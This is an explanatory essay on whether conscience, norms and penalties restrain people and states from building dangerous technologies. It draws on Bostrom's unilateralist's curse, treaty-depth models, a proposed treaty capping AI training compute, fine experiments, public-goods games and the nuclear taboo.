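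With less drastic enforcement, authorities often cannot find the work they are supposed to stop. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviews attempts to ban technologies ranging from margarine to nuclear weapons. He writes that "none of the bans have been watertight", but finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. The American government could not contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code was so easy to copy. Human reproductive cloning has stayed rare, but Sandberg attributes that to low demand.

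Ordinary enforcement works worst against cheap, concealable technologies, which are also the ones that make it so dangerous to rely on everyone's conscience. Only surveillance like the Panopticon's would detect their misuse, and even its officers would have to distinguish an attack from legitimate work that looked similar. Sandberg finds, however, that bans affect research more than they affect criminals, because researchers mostly work openly and want funding and prestige. An imperfect ban could therefore slow the invention of a weapon even if it would not stop a determined person from using one.

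The enforcers would have to restrain themselves too. In Bostrom's scenario, both software and people monitor the Panopticon's officers, which again raises the question of who controls the controllers. He also suggests that a world authority might keep some nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rebuild its own. Those weapons would need trustworthy custodians, and he notes that at one point during the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

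A defender of enforcement can answer with the table above. If ten supervisors could keep a thousand laboratories within the limits, the public would depend on the self-restraint of ten people instead of a thousand, and the chance of a breach would fall from 63% to 1%. This is a gain if the supervisors are at least as reliable as the scientists and cannot do more damage, though people with the power to control everybody else probably could.

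### When every actor means well

The apocalyptic residual consists of people with terrible motives. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a different problem, which arises even if everyone wants only the common good. Suppose a group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help others develop defences, or help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think it too risky, but the member who most underestimates the danger disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, which settles the matter for everyone.

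In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each of N people estimates V with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F gives the probability that an error falls below a certain size, the chance that at least one person wrongly goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone then has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is biased or selfish, because the highest estimate decides the outcome and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

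In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a few imported rabbits in Australia, expecting little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. The four governments thought to know the mechanism had all kept it secret, but the staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that publishing would do more good than harm.

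The apocalyptic residual and the unilateralist's curse both become worse as the number of actors grows, but they call for different remedies. Better motives would reduce only the apocalyptic residual. A scientist who has internalised a norm against causing harm may feel no guilt about publishing, because she thinks publication will prevent harm. Penalties could work better on her than on a mass murderer, since she probably cares about her career and freedom.

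Bostrom and colleagues nevertheless propose a norm as the main remedy. Their "principle of conformity" says that someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect of the curse, though she may keep her own opinion. She could share her evidence with the others, support a majority vote and accept the result, or defer to existing laws and institutions. If she cannot communicate with the others, she could act only when she thinks a majority would agree, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where the true values vary as much as the errors, the best threshold rises from 0.54 with two people to 1 with four.

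Dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that, judging by history, its principle might not have improved matters overall, and a reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession against it. The original paper answers that successful dissent may be easier to remember than failed dissent, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a little more of it did good. Neither answer settles how much conformity to demand today. For technologies that could cause irreversible mass death, however, one wrong decision to proceed could outweigh many useful acts of defiance.

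### Treaties that ask for little

States comply with most of their treaties, usually without the threat of punishment. In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that enforcement had contributed little to this record. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes outside anyone's control. They thought better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and greater transparency would achieve more than sanctions.

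Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but denied that this made enforcement unimportant. They imagined a school-board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three quarters. Both districts' orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier pieces. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, and they may avoid those they expect somebody to break.

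On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. Both would benefit from lower tariffs, but each could gain in the short run by cheating, so each threatens to raise its tariff again if the other cheats. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of two periods of punishment. As cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Beyond a cut of about 37%, even the threat of permanent punishment is not enough to prevent cheating. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern explains why states might sign only shallow treaties if they cannot enforce deep ones.

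Cold War arms control fits this pattern. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly existing levels, and the second allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Trade agreements became stricter and easier to enforce at the same time. Members of the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper cuts and created the World Trade Organization, they made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member opposed it.

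The Washington Naval Treaty, signed after the First World War, required more of its members, and they often broke it. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected, so verification alone would have done little good.

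Downs and colleagues admit that some deep treaties have not provided for punishment. One eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and another cut the two countries' strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues suggest that these treaties may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. This explanation is less convincing for the missile treaty, signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended.

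Their measure can also miss the effect of norms. If a government already regards a weapon as abhorrent, a treaty against it will require no change in behaviour and will count as shallow, even though the norm may have restrained that government far more than any treaty. We would therefore expect shallow treaties with high compliance whether states had promised little or had internalised the limit before signing.

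Enforcing a treaty on a dangerous technology is harder than enforcing one on tariffs. A country can answer a tariff with a tariff, but if it answers a forbidden weapons programme by starting its own, the danger spreads. If the first violation gives a state a decisive advantage or causes a catastrophe, it may be too late to punish that state. Economic sanctions are another option, but the Chayeses pointed out that only major powers can impose them alone, and that they usually work better against weak and economically vulnerable countries. A great power that breaks the treaty therefore has much less to fear from them.

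### Private rewards and powerful states

Professions, companies and laboratories can set their own norms, but their members may profit from breaking them. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that such governance below the level of the state reduces some risks but is insufficient when the private rewards of a harmful action exceed the social penalties, as they expect with AI. A company may gain more from being first to sell a powerful system than it loses from other researchers' disapproval.

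Their argument concerns G and R in the decision model. It shows that stigma may be too weak, but leaves open whether developers' own convictions, M, might still restrain them. If a conscientious company refuses to build a dangerous system, a less scrupulous competitor can still build it.

National law could apply the same standard to every company in a country, but Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments will hesitate to do so if they fear that rival countries will go faster. Some international arrangement is then necessary, and each option has a weakness. States could stop further countries from acquiring the technology and agree on norms for its use, as they have done with nuclear weapons. This option has the best historical precedent, but it leaves the technology with the states that already have it. States could also agree on limits and verify them, but great powers have never accepted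 inspections as intrusive as the nuclear inspectorate's, which take place mostly in regional powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. Cyber weapons are even harder to limit this way because they depend on secrecy and lose most of their value once a rival has inspected them.

A third option is to give one international organisation control of the most advanced AI. This would need less intrusive monitoring, but states would give up some sovereignty, and nobody could easily restrain the organisation. One country might also gain such control without anyone's agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

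### A treaty to stop superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty based on legal prohibition and verification. They want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, which could take decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this, and that every country must take part because the danger would be the same wherever somebody built it.

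The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially govern it. The treaty would limit how much computation developers could use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that much computation to train.

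Inspectors would monitor chips because they could not watch every programmer. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips in those facilities were running existing models or training new ones. On Sandberg's criteria, chips are a much more promising target for enforcement than a technology that someone could develop in a kitchen.

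The treaty would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, what requires 10²⁴ FLOP today would require about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which developers would need approval. If this continued, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues oppose. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. This part of the treaty would therefore depend partly on scientists accepting the ban enough to report colleagues who break it.

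Coalition members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions and then, if necessary, with other measures to disrupt the project. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the proposal. In mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to it. A member state might hide a project, and because the treaty would leave existing chips intact, a state that left it could quickly start training dangerous systems. A new method that needed much less computation could defeat the monitoring with little warning. Inspections might leak secrets. Governments could also misuse the power to track researchers and centralise computing, although Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would give a few people even more power.

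Sanctions might stop a small country, but it is hard to see what could stop the United States or China. The authors think that both countries' leaders would support a halt if they understood the risk. Enforcing the treaty would depend on persuading them, because their governments would be both its chief enforcers and the members best able to break it. If either government suspected the other of running a secret project, its leaders would have to choose between keeping the agreement and trying to build superintelligence first.

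## Whether laws and penalties strengthen or weaken inner restraint

The proposed treaty on superintelligence would rely on both scientists' consciences and inspectors. People who hold the third view think most rules work this way. They say a law gets much of its force from norms, which weaken when people break them with impunity. They also warn that a badly designed penalty can damage the norm it was meant to support. In the decision model, M would then fall as F rose, and adding a penalty could reduce compliance.

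### How law can support a norm

In *Do Good Laws Make Good Citizens?* (2000) and related articles, the legal economist Robert Cooter explained how a law can change conduct even if the police hardly enforce it. A law expresses what a community expects, so it affects what people think others will do. When an airport bans smoking, for example, a traveller who dislikes smoke becomes more willing to complain, and a smoker expects bystanders to take the traveller's side.

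Suppose 20% of people will always obey a rule, 20% never will, and the other 60% will obey if they expect at least half of the population to do so. If the 60% expect little compliance, only 20% of people obey, which confirms their expectation. If a new law convinces the 60% that most people will obey, compliance rises to 80%, which confirms that expectation too. The law has then changed behaviour without anyone being punished. But if the 60% expect most people to ignore the law, compliance stays at 20%.

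Cooter also offered an economic account of internalisation. Employers, business partners and friends prefer people they can trust, and those who know someone well are hard to fool, so the easiest way to seem honest may be to become honest. A rational person may then adopt a norm because it leaves her better off by both her old standards and her new ones. Officials can do little to bring this about directly, because they cannot see what citizens really value. Families, friends and colleagues see more of it. Cooter therefore thought the state should keep law close to morality, so that people who already enforce moral norms on one another will also support the law.

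This mechanism works only if the people around a potential defector disapprove of the forbidden act. But in a secret weapons laboratory, a scientist's closest colleagues may admire her for doing it.

*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, draws on telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and second interviews with 804 of them a year later. Interviewers asked how often people broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting, whether they thought these acts were wrong, how likely they thought the police were to catch them, and whether they felt obliged to obey the authorities. Compliance was most closely associated with believing that the acts were wrong. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate also reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler accounted for their fear of punishment. Their view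 of the authorities depended more on whether officials had listened to them, been impartial and shown them respect than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

Tyler relied on people's own reports of their minor offences, and law-abiding people may be more inclined to think well of the police. If he was right that fair procedures lead people to obey the law, they give governments a cheaper way to secure compliance than surveillance. But a scientist who obeys her government because she thinks it legitimate has a reason to follow its laws against a forbidden weapon, and the same reason to help if it secretly orders her to build one.

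In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that shared a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal and made and enforced their own rules for using it. Many economists had expected such groups to ruin the resource unless the state took control or divided it into private property, but these groups had avoided that outcome, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, villagers could not send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule, and the official kept half of each fine.

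In several of the irrigation systems she examined, farmers took water in turns. A farmer whose turn was ending wanted to keep the water a little longer, but the next farmer was already waiting for it. Each could watch the other with almost no effort, so the community didn't need many inspectors.

Long-lasting systems also tended to have clear membership, rules that suited local conditions and that most users could help change, and cheap ways of settling disputes. Penalties usually began small and grew with repeated or serious offences. Ostrom thought that a small first penalty reminded the offender of the rule and showed others that somebody was enforcing it. She thought a heavy fine on a normally reliable person who broke a rule in an emergency could make him resentful and less willing to comply later. In her account, users kept the rules partly because they could see that most others did.

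Ostrom compared these systems with others that had failed, but case studies can't show how much each feature contributed. The villagers she studied also had advantages that governments lack when they try to control a dangerous technology. They knew one another and could see most violations, and a pasture could recover from a few extra cows. Small first penalties would suit a laboratory that filed its safety records late, but not one that had released a pathogen.

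### Fines that backfired

Baum argued that people's reactions can decide whether a law works. The best-known evidence that a penalty can provoke the wrong reaction comes from an experiment in Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), which recorded how often parents came late to ten private day-care centres in Haifa over twenty weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child still there ten minutes after closing time. The other four introduced no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

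Averaging the results for each group gives these numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres with the fine, and it stayed high when the fine ended.

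Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations. One is that the fine weakened a norm. Parents had felt that a teacher who waited with their child was doing them a kindness, which they should not abuse. Once lateness had a price, they could buy as much of it as they liked without guilt. The other explanation doesn't involve norms. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so they may have worried that a centre would eventually expel their child. The fine suggested that the worst they faced was a charge of 10 shekels.

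In the decision model, M fell if parents stopped feeling guilty. If they stopped fearing expulsion, the penalty they expected fell, even though the centre had just introduced a fine. Only the loss of guilt is crowding out, and the experiment cannot show whether parents lost their guilt or their fear. The loss of fear more easily explains what happened after the fine ended, since parents who had learned that the manager was lenient had no reason to change their minds. To explain the same result by norms, Gneezy and Rustichini had to suppose that parents kept treating lateness as a commodity once it was free again. They admitted that needing three norms to explain three facts was not ideal.

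Gneezy and Rustichini had also chosen a small fine. At the time, a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. They accepted that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

Fines had the opposite effect in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which in January 2013 began to fine parents who were late to its thirty-two after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell by roughly 40%, from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They give three likely reasons. The town designed the scheme with a working group that included parents, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff rather than by its cost. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

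These features resemble those of Ostrom's successful villages, but the town introduced them all at once and had no comparison group. Lateness was rare to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups by Deschamps and Pénin's estimate, and the town had already been sending late parents letters of reproach. The threat of exclusion alone could explain much of the improvement, because it removed the reassurance that the fine in Haifa may have given parents.

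Researchers have also described the day-care situation to online respondents and asked what they would do. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, showed very little sign of losing their social motives, and returned to their original answers when the fine ended. A similar survey about reporting income for tax produced the same pattern. These surveys do not refute what happened in Haifa, because people may not predict their own behaviour well, but they make it risky to assume that fines usually backfire.

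Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, found a reason why studies of averages might miss crowding out. They paid participants in advance to do a tedious task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. One group faced no fine for this, another a small fine, and a third a fine in proportion to the extra work. The partner received any fine. Average performance was the same in all three groups, because the fines made participants who generally cared about others less likely to do the work and more selfish participants more likely to do it.

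In another version of the experiment, the fine went to the experimenter and no longer compensated the partner, so participants could not easily treat it as the price of leaving the partner with the work. This time the fine increased compliance among those who cared about others. Such people therefore responded well or badly to a fine depending on whether they saw it as a punishment or as payment for leaving the work to someone else.

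*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), by the economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes, surveyed fifty experiments on incentives and concern for others. It found that incentives often crowded out people's better motives. Less commonly, they strengthened those motives, which economists call crowding in. Crowding out therefore extends well beyond late parents, though in many of these cases it makes an incentive less effective without making it useless.

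### Diplomats who could not be fined

Economists were able to observe norms and penalties in the same population by studying how United Nations diplomats parked in Manhattan. The diplomats have legal immunity, so until late 2002 New York could ticket their cars but could not make them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, totalling over $18 million.

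Some diplomats obey parking rules even when they have no penalties to fear. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) found enormous differences in diplomats' parking violations among 149 countries. Kuwait's mission had 249 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year and Egypt's had 141, while the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Japan had none. Diplomats from countries that surveys rate as more corrupt left more tickets unpaid, even after Fisman and Miguel controlled for national income, region and mission size. Going from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer violations.

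Corruption at home was still a poor predictor of any one country's unpaid tickets. Before the adjustments, the correlation between the two was only about 0.18, and Kuwait, the worst offender, had a fairly good corruption score.

In October 2002 New York City gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid parking tickets. Parking violations by diplomats fell by about 98%. Fisman and Miguel conclude that norms and enforcement both matter, and that enforcement had the larger effect in this setting.

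Fisman and Miguel also found no sign that the threat of penalties crowded out the inner restraint of diplomats from less corrupt countries. If it had, violations should have fallen proportionately less among them, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. There is some evidence that a lack of enforcement weakened norms. Unpaid violations increased the longer diplomats stayed in New York, and in proportional terms they increased fastest among those from less corrupt countries. This happened almost entirely before the crackdown. These diplomats may have learned from experience, or from colleagues, that they would not be punished. But when Fisman and Miguel followed changes within each diplomat's record, the difference between more and less corrupt countries was no longer statistically significant.

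The tickets also can't show that the well-behaved diplomats were following their consciences. A Norwegian may have paid for a parking space because she feared embarrassment at home, which is part of R in the decision model. However, Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject, most of them about the general problem. A former city official told them that missions rarely, if ever, punished their staff for tickets. Fear of exposure is therefore less likely to be the main explanation, but the diplomats may still have feared the disapproval of colleagues at the same mission.

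### Punishment among equals

New York had a city government to remove the plates, but experimenters have also studied groups in which nobody is in charge, usually with a public-goods game. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared project. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gets 1.6 but the contributor gets only 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

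Players usually contribute a fair amount at first, then give less as the game goes on. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute the decline to people who will cooperate if others do, but want to give slightly less than the others. A norm can therefore break down even if few people set out to exploit it. For example, if everyone gave 90% of what the others had given in the previous round, an initial contribution of 20 tokens would fall to about 7 after ten rounds.

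In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players in a public goods game see what each of the others had contributed and then pay to reduce others' earnings. Players punished free riders heavily, even though doing so cost them money and brought them no material benefit, and they punished a player more the further he fell below the group's standard. When the groups changed every round, players contributed a little under a fifth of their tokens without the option to punish and nearly three fifths with it.

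In a follow-up with 240 students, published in 2002, nobody met the same partner twice, so punishing a free rider could benefit only strangers. More than four fifths of the students still punished someone at least once, which Fehr and Gächter attributed to anger at people who did not contribute. These students seem to have internalised a norm of fairness strongly enough to pay to uphold it. The free riders may not have internalised it. Contributions fell again when the experimenters removed the option to punish, so a few rounds of punishment had changed what people did without giving them a lasting motive to contribute.

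Experiments like these would matter less if people avoided groups that punish, but most participants in one study ended up choosing them. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, repeated a 2006 experiment with 1,008 participants at laboratories in seven European countries. The original had 84 participants at one laboratory. In each of thirty rounds, participants chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. By the last round, the share choosing sanctions ranged from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich. Participants in Zurich who chose sanctions contributed an average of 19.8 out of 20 tokens, against 2.0 in the groups without sanctions.

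In five of the seven laboratories, the result met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, members of the sanctioning groups did not earn significantly more in the last round than members of the groups without sanctions. The gap in contributions overstates the effect of sanctions on any one person, because players chose their own groups, and those still in the groups without sanctions at the end may have been the least cooperative.

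In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter found much larger differences when they looked beyond Western Europe. They ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In some cities, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some may have been taking revenge for earlier punishment, which they could not trace to a particular player, and others may have resented people whose generosity made them look bad. Where such punishment was common, the option to punish did little or nothing to increase cooperation.

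Punishment of people who cooperated was more common in societies where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging and the rule of law was weak. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (2013), a meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange, fits this finding. Across 83 studies with 7,361 participants, it found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where people trusted each other more.

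### How a capacity for internalisation could evolve

The students who punished strangers lost money by doing so. *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norm Internalization* (2017), by Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson, uses computer simulations to examine how motives like the students' could have survived natural selection.

Their simulated people live in groups that either overcome a natural challenge together or compete with other groups. Each person decides whether to contribute to the group's effort and whether to punish those who don't, and both are costly. A simplified form of their assumption is that people choose the actions that maximise

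U = (1 − η) × material payoff + η × value of following the norm

where η, a heritable trait between 0 and 1, measures how far someone has internalised the norm. At zero, only material payoffs count. At one, a person follows the norm whatever it costs. Gavrilets and Richerson start the population near zero. People who do well materially leave more offspring, and so do members of successful groups, so η can spread if its benefits to a group outweigh its cost to the individual.

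Internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, but it evolved much more easily, and affected behaviour much more, when groups promoted punishing free riders. Promoting contributions alone had little effect. One reason is that punishment makes contributing worthwhile even for selfish people, so those who contribute out of conviction lose less by it. On this account, external penalties helped create the conditions in which conscience could develop.

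Most of the simulated people ended up with an intermediate level of internalisation. Some runs also produced a few people who would make extreme sacrifices for the group and a few who were unaffected by norms. That last group resembles the people Bostrom worries about, but its size depends on the model's assumptions and is not an estimate of how many such people exist. The simulations show how a capacity to internalise norms could have evolved over many generations. They do not show whether a new penalty will strengthen a particular norm within a few years, and Gavrilets and Richerson assume that penalties leave people's inner motives intact, so crowding out cannot occur in their model.

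### When penalties help and when they harm

The effect of a penalty depends on both its size and what people learn from it. Parents in Haifa learned from a small, fixed charge that lateness was cheap and that nothing worse would follow. When diplomats were threatened with losing their licence plates, they learned that their years of impunity were over. Penalties seem to support a norm when people understand them as condemnation, think the rule and its enforcers are fair, and see that others are treated the same way. They are more likely to harm it when they resemble a price, when they compensate the victim and so seem to settle the matter, or when people distrust whoever imposes them. These conditions come from comparing different studies, and few experiments have varied several of them at once.

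In the decision model, raising the formal penalty backfires if it lowers M by more than it raises the expected penalty. Suppose a government raises the formal penalty by 200 and resentment lowers M by 15. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected penalty rises by 40, so total restraint rises by 25. If the chance is only 0.05, the expected penalty rises by 10, and total restraint falls by 5. Crowding out is therefore most dangerous where violations are easiest to hide. A government that wants to punish secret research more severely should first find out whether it can detect more of it, since heavier penalties without better detection risk losing the cooperation of honest researchers.

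A lack of penalties can also weaken restraint, because people who would gladly cooperate may stop if they see others getting away with a breach, as they did in the public-goods games. In that situation, penalising a few defectors protects the norm among everyone else, including people who don't need the threat themselves.

### From students and parents to states

These findings apply only loosely to states and weapons. Nearly all the studies measure averages, but the danger from a catastrophic technology lies in the exceptions. Diplomats' unpaid parking tickets fell by 98%, which reduced the problem to a minor nuisance, yet roughly 1,700 more tickets went unpaid over the next three years. Even among the players in Zurich, who gave almost everything, a few held something back.

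The violations were also mostly easy to see. The day-care staff knew which parents were late, New York's wardens could read the number plates, and the players saw each contribution on a screen. Penalties look more effective in such settings than they would against a hidden laboratory. Everyone could also try again. Players who lost tokens to a free rider could punish that person and recover in the next round, but states may not get another chance after the first use of an engineered pathogen.

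Crowding out may affect a government deciding whether to build a weapon less than it affected the parents in Haifa. If a leader who fears invasion starts a weapons programme, it is unlikely to be because a fine has relieved her guilt. The effect is easier to imagine in a company, where managers might treat a modest fine as the price of skipping a safety test. None of the experiments tested either case.

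Finnemore and Sikkink's stages suggest one way penalties could help states internalise a norm, since governments that first adopt it under pressure may later take it for granted. Laboratory games last an hour or two, too short a time to observe that process. Diplomats' behaviour after the crackdown cannot reveal it either, because the threat of penalties remained.

The games in which equals punish each other are the closest of these settings to international politics, because states must also give something up to punish one another. Punishment in these games can fail when players use it for revenge or against those who behave well. But the players had equal power to harm one another, unlike great powers and weak states.

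## Why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war in the eighty-one years since. Several have fought opponents without nuclear weapons, and the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan accepted defeat without using theirs. Such wars are the main test of whether a norm can restrain a powerful state when the state might gain by breaking it.

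The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 is a better test of whether leaders fear condemnation than of whether conscience restrains them, because nobody could hide a nuclear attack. A leader who holds back may be avoiding a loss of standing (R in the decision model) rather than guilt (M).

### The argument for a taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in a 1999 article and in her book *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a taboo has helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons. She accepts that deterrence mattered but thinks it cannot fully explain why they have not been used. In her account, revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew into a belief that nuclear weapons, however small, are different in kind from all others. Some leaders came to share this belief, and others feared the reaction of people who did.

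Tannenwald's most important case is the Korean War. North Korea and China had no nuclear weapons, and their Soviet ally had only a small arsenal. Many people in President Eisenhower's administration thought atomic weapons could help defeat the Chinese forces. She argues that concern about public opinion, at home and abroad, held Eisenhower back. One American official noted that atomic bombing would have a vastly different effect on world opinion from conventional bombing, even if the military results were identical.

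Eisenhower had not internalised the norm. In March 1953 he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. They saw the taboo as an obstacle, which is good evidence that it existed, but the restraint came from other people's disapproval. The case is also incomplete, because the administration was still planning to use atomic weapons if the peace talks failed, and the armistice of July 1953 meant that it never had to decide whether to use them.

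American leaders gave less thought to using nuclear weapons in Vietnam than in Korea, although the Vietnam War lasted longer and went worse. When General William Westmoreland set up a small group in 1968 to study their use near the besieged base at Khe Sanh, Washington told him to stop, partly for fear that the press would find out. By the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush had privately ruled out a nuclear response even if Iraq used chemical weapons. Tannenwald sees this declining interest as evidence of a norm taking hold. But American conventional forces also improved over those decades, so leaders had less need of nuclear weapons in each war. Goddard and Larkin also cite the historian Lynn Eden's finding that officials debated nuclear use throughout the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and to some extent in 1991.

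### Retaliation, usefulness and reputation

The usual rival explanation is deterrence. A leader who expects nuclear retaliation will not strike first, whatever his moral views. This explains restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union better than restraint towards countries without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam and Iraq, though it can cover some of those cases. A nuclear-armed ally of the victim might retaliate, or the attacker might fear making it easier for others to use nuclear weapons against his own country later.

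Nuclear weapons may also be less useful than they look. In 1954 American officials considered using them to save a French garrison besieged at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. According to *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (National Security Desk, 2026), they decided against it because it would not have worked. The enemy's guns were spread along the ridges around the valley, and French troops were too close to them. Britain also refused to take part in any intervention. In 1991 Colin Powell, then the most senior American military officer, had his staff study nuclear strikes on the Iraqi army. They found that seriously damaging even one division dispersed in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

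In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul takes a position between deterrence and taboo. He thinks states have a tradition of not using nuclear weapons, which began in prudence and became stronger each time a leader kept to it. Breaking it would damage the user's reputation and set a precedent that could harm everyone, including the user. A leader who follows a tradition can still consider breaking it and may do so if enough is at stake, whereas a taboo in the strict sense would keep the leader from considering it at all. In the decision model, Paul's explanation depends mainly on R and on the future harm from the precedent.

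The dispute is partly over how to define "taboo". The political scientist Harald Müller argues that a taboo allows no exceptions. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery compare the nuclear taboo with the taboo on killing, which most people believe in while allowing self-defence. By Müller's definition, Eisenhower's deliberations about using nuclear weapons show that there was no taboo in 1953. By the looser definition, a taboo could have existed despite those deliberations, but a taboo that gives way when a state fears for its survival is hard to distinguish from Paul's tradition of non-use.

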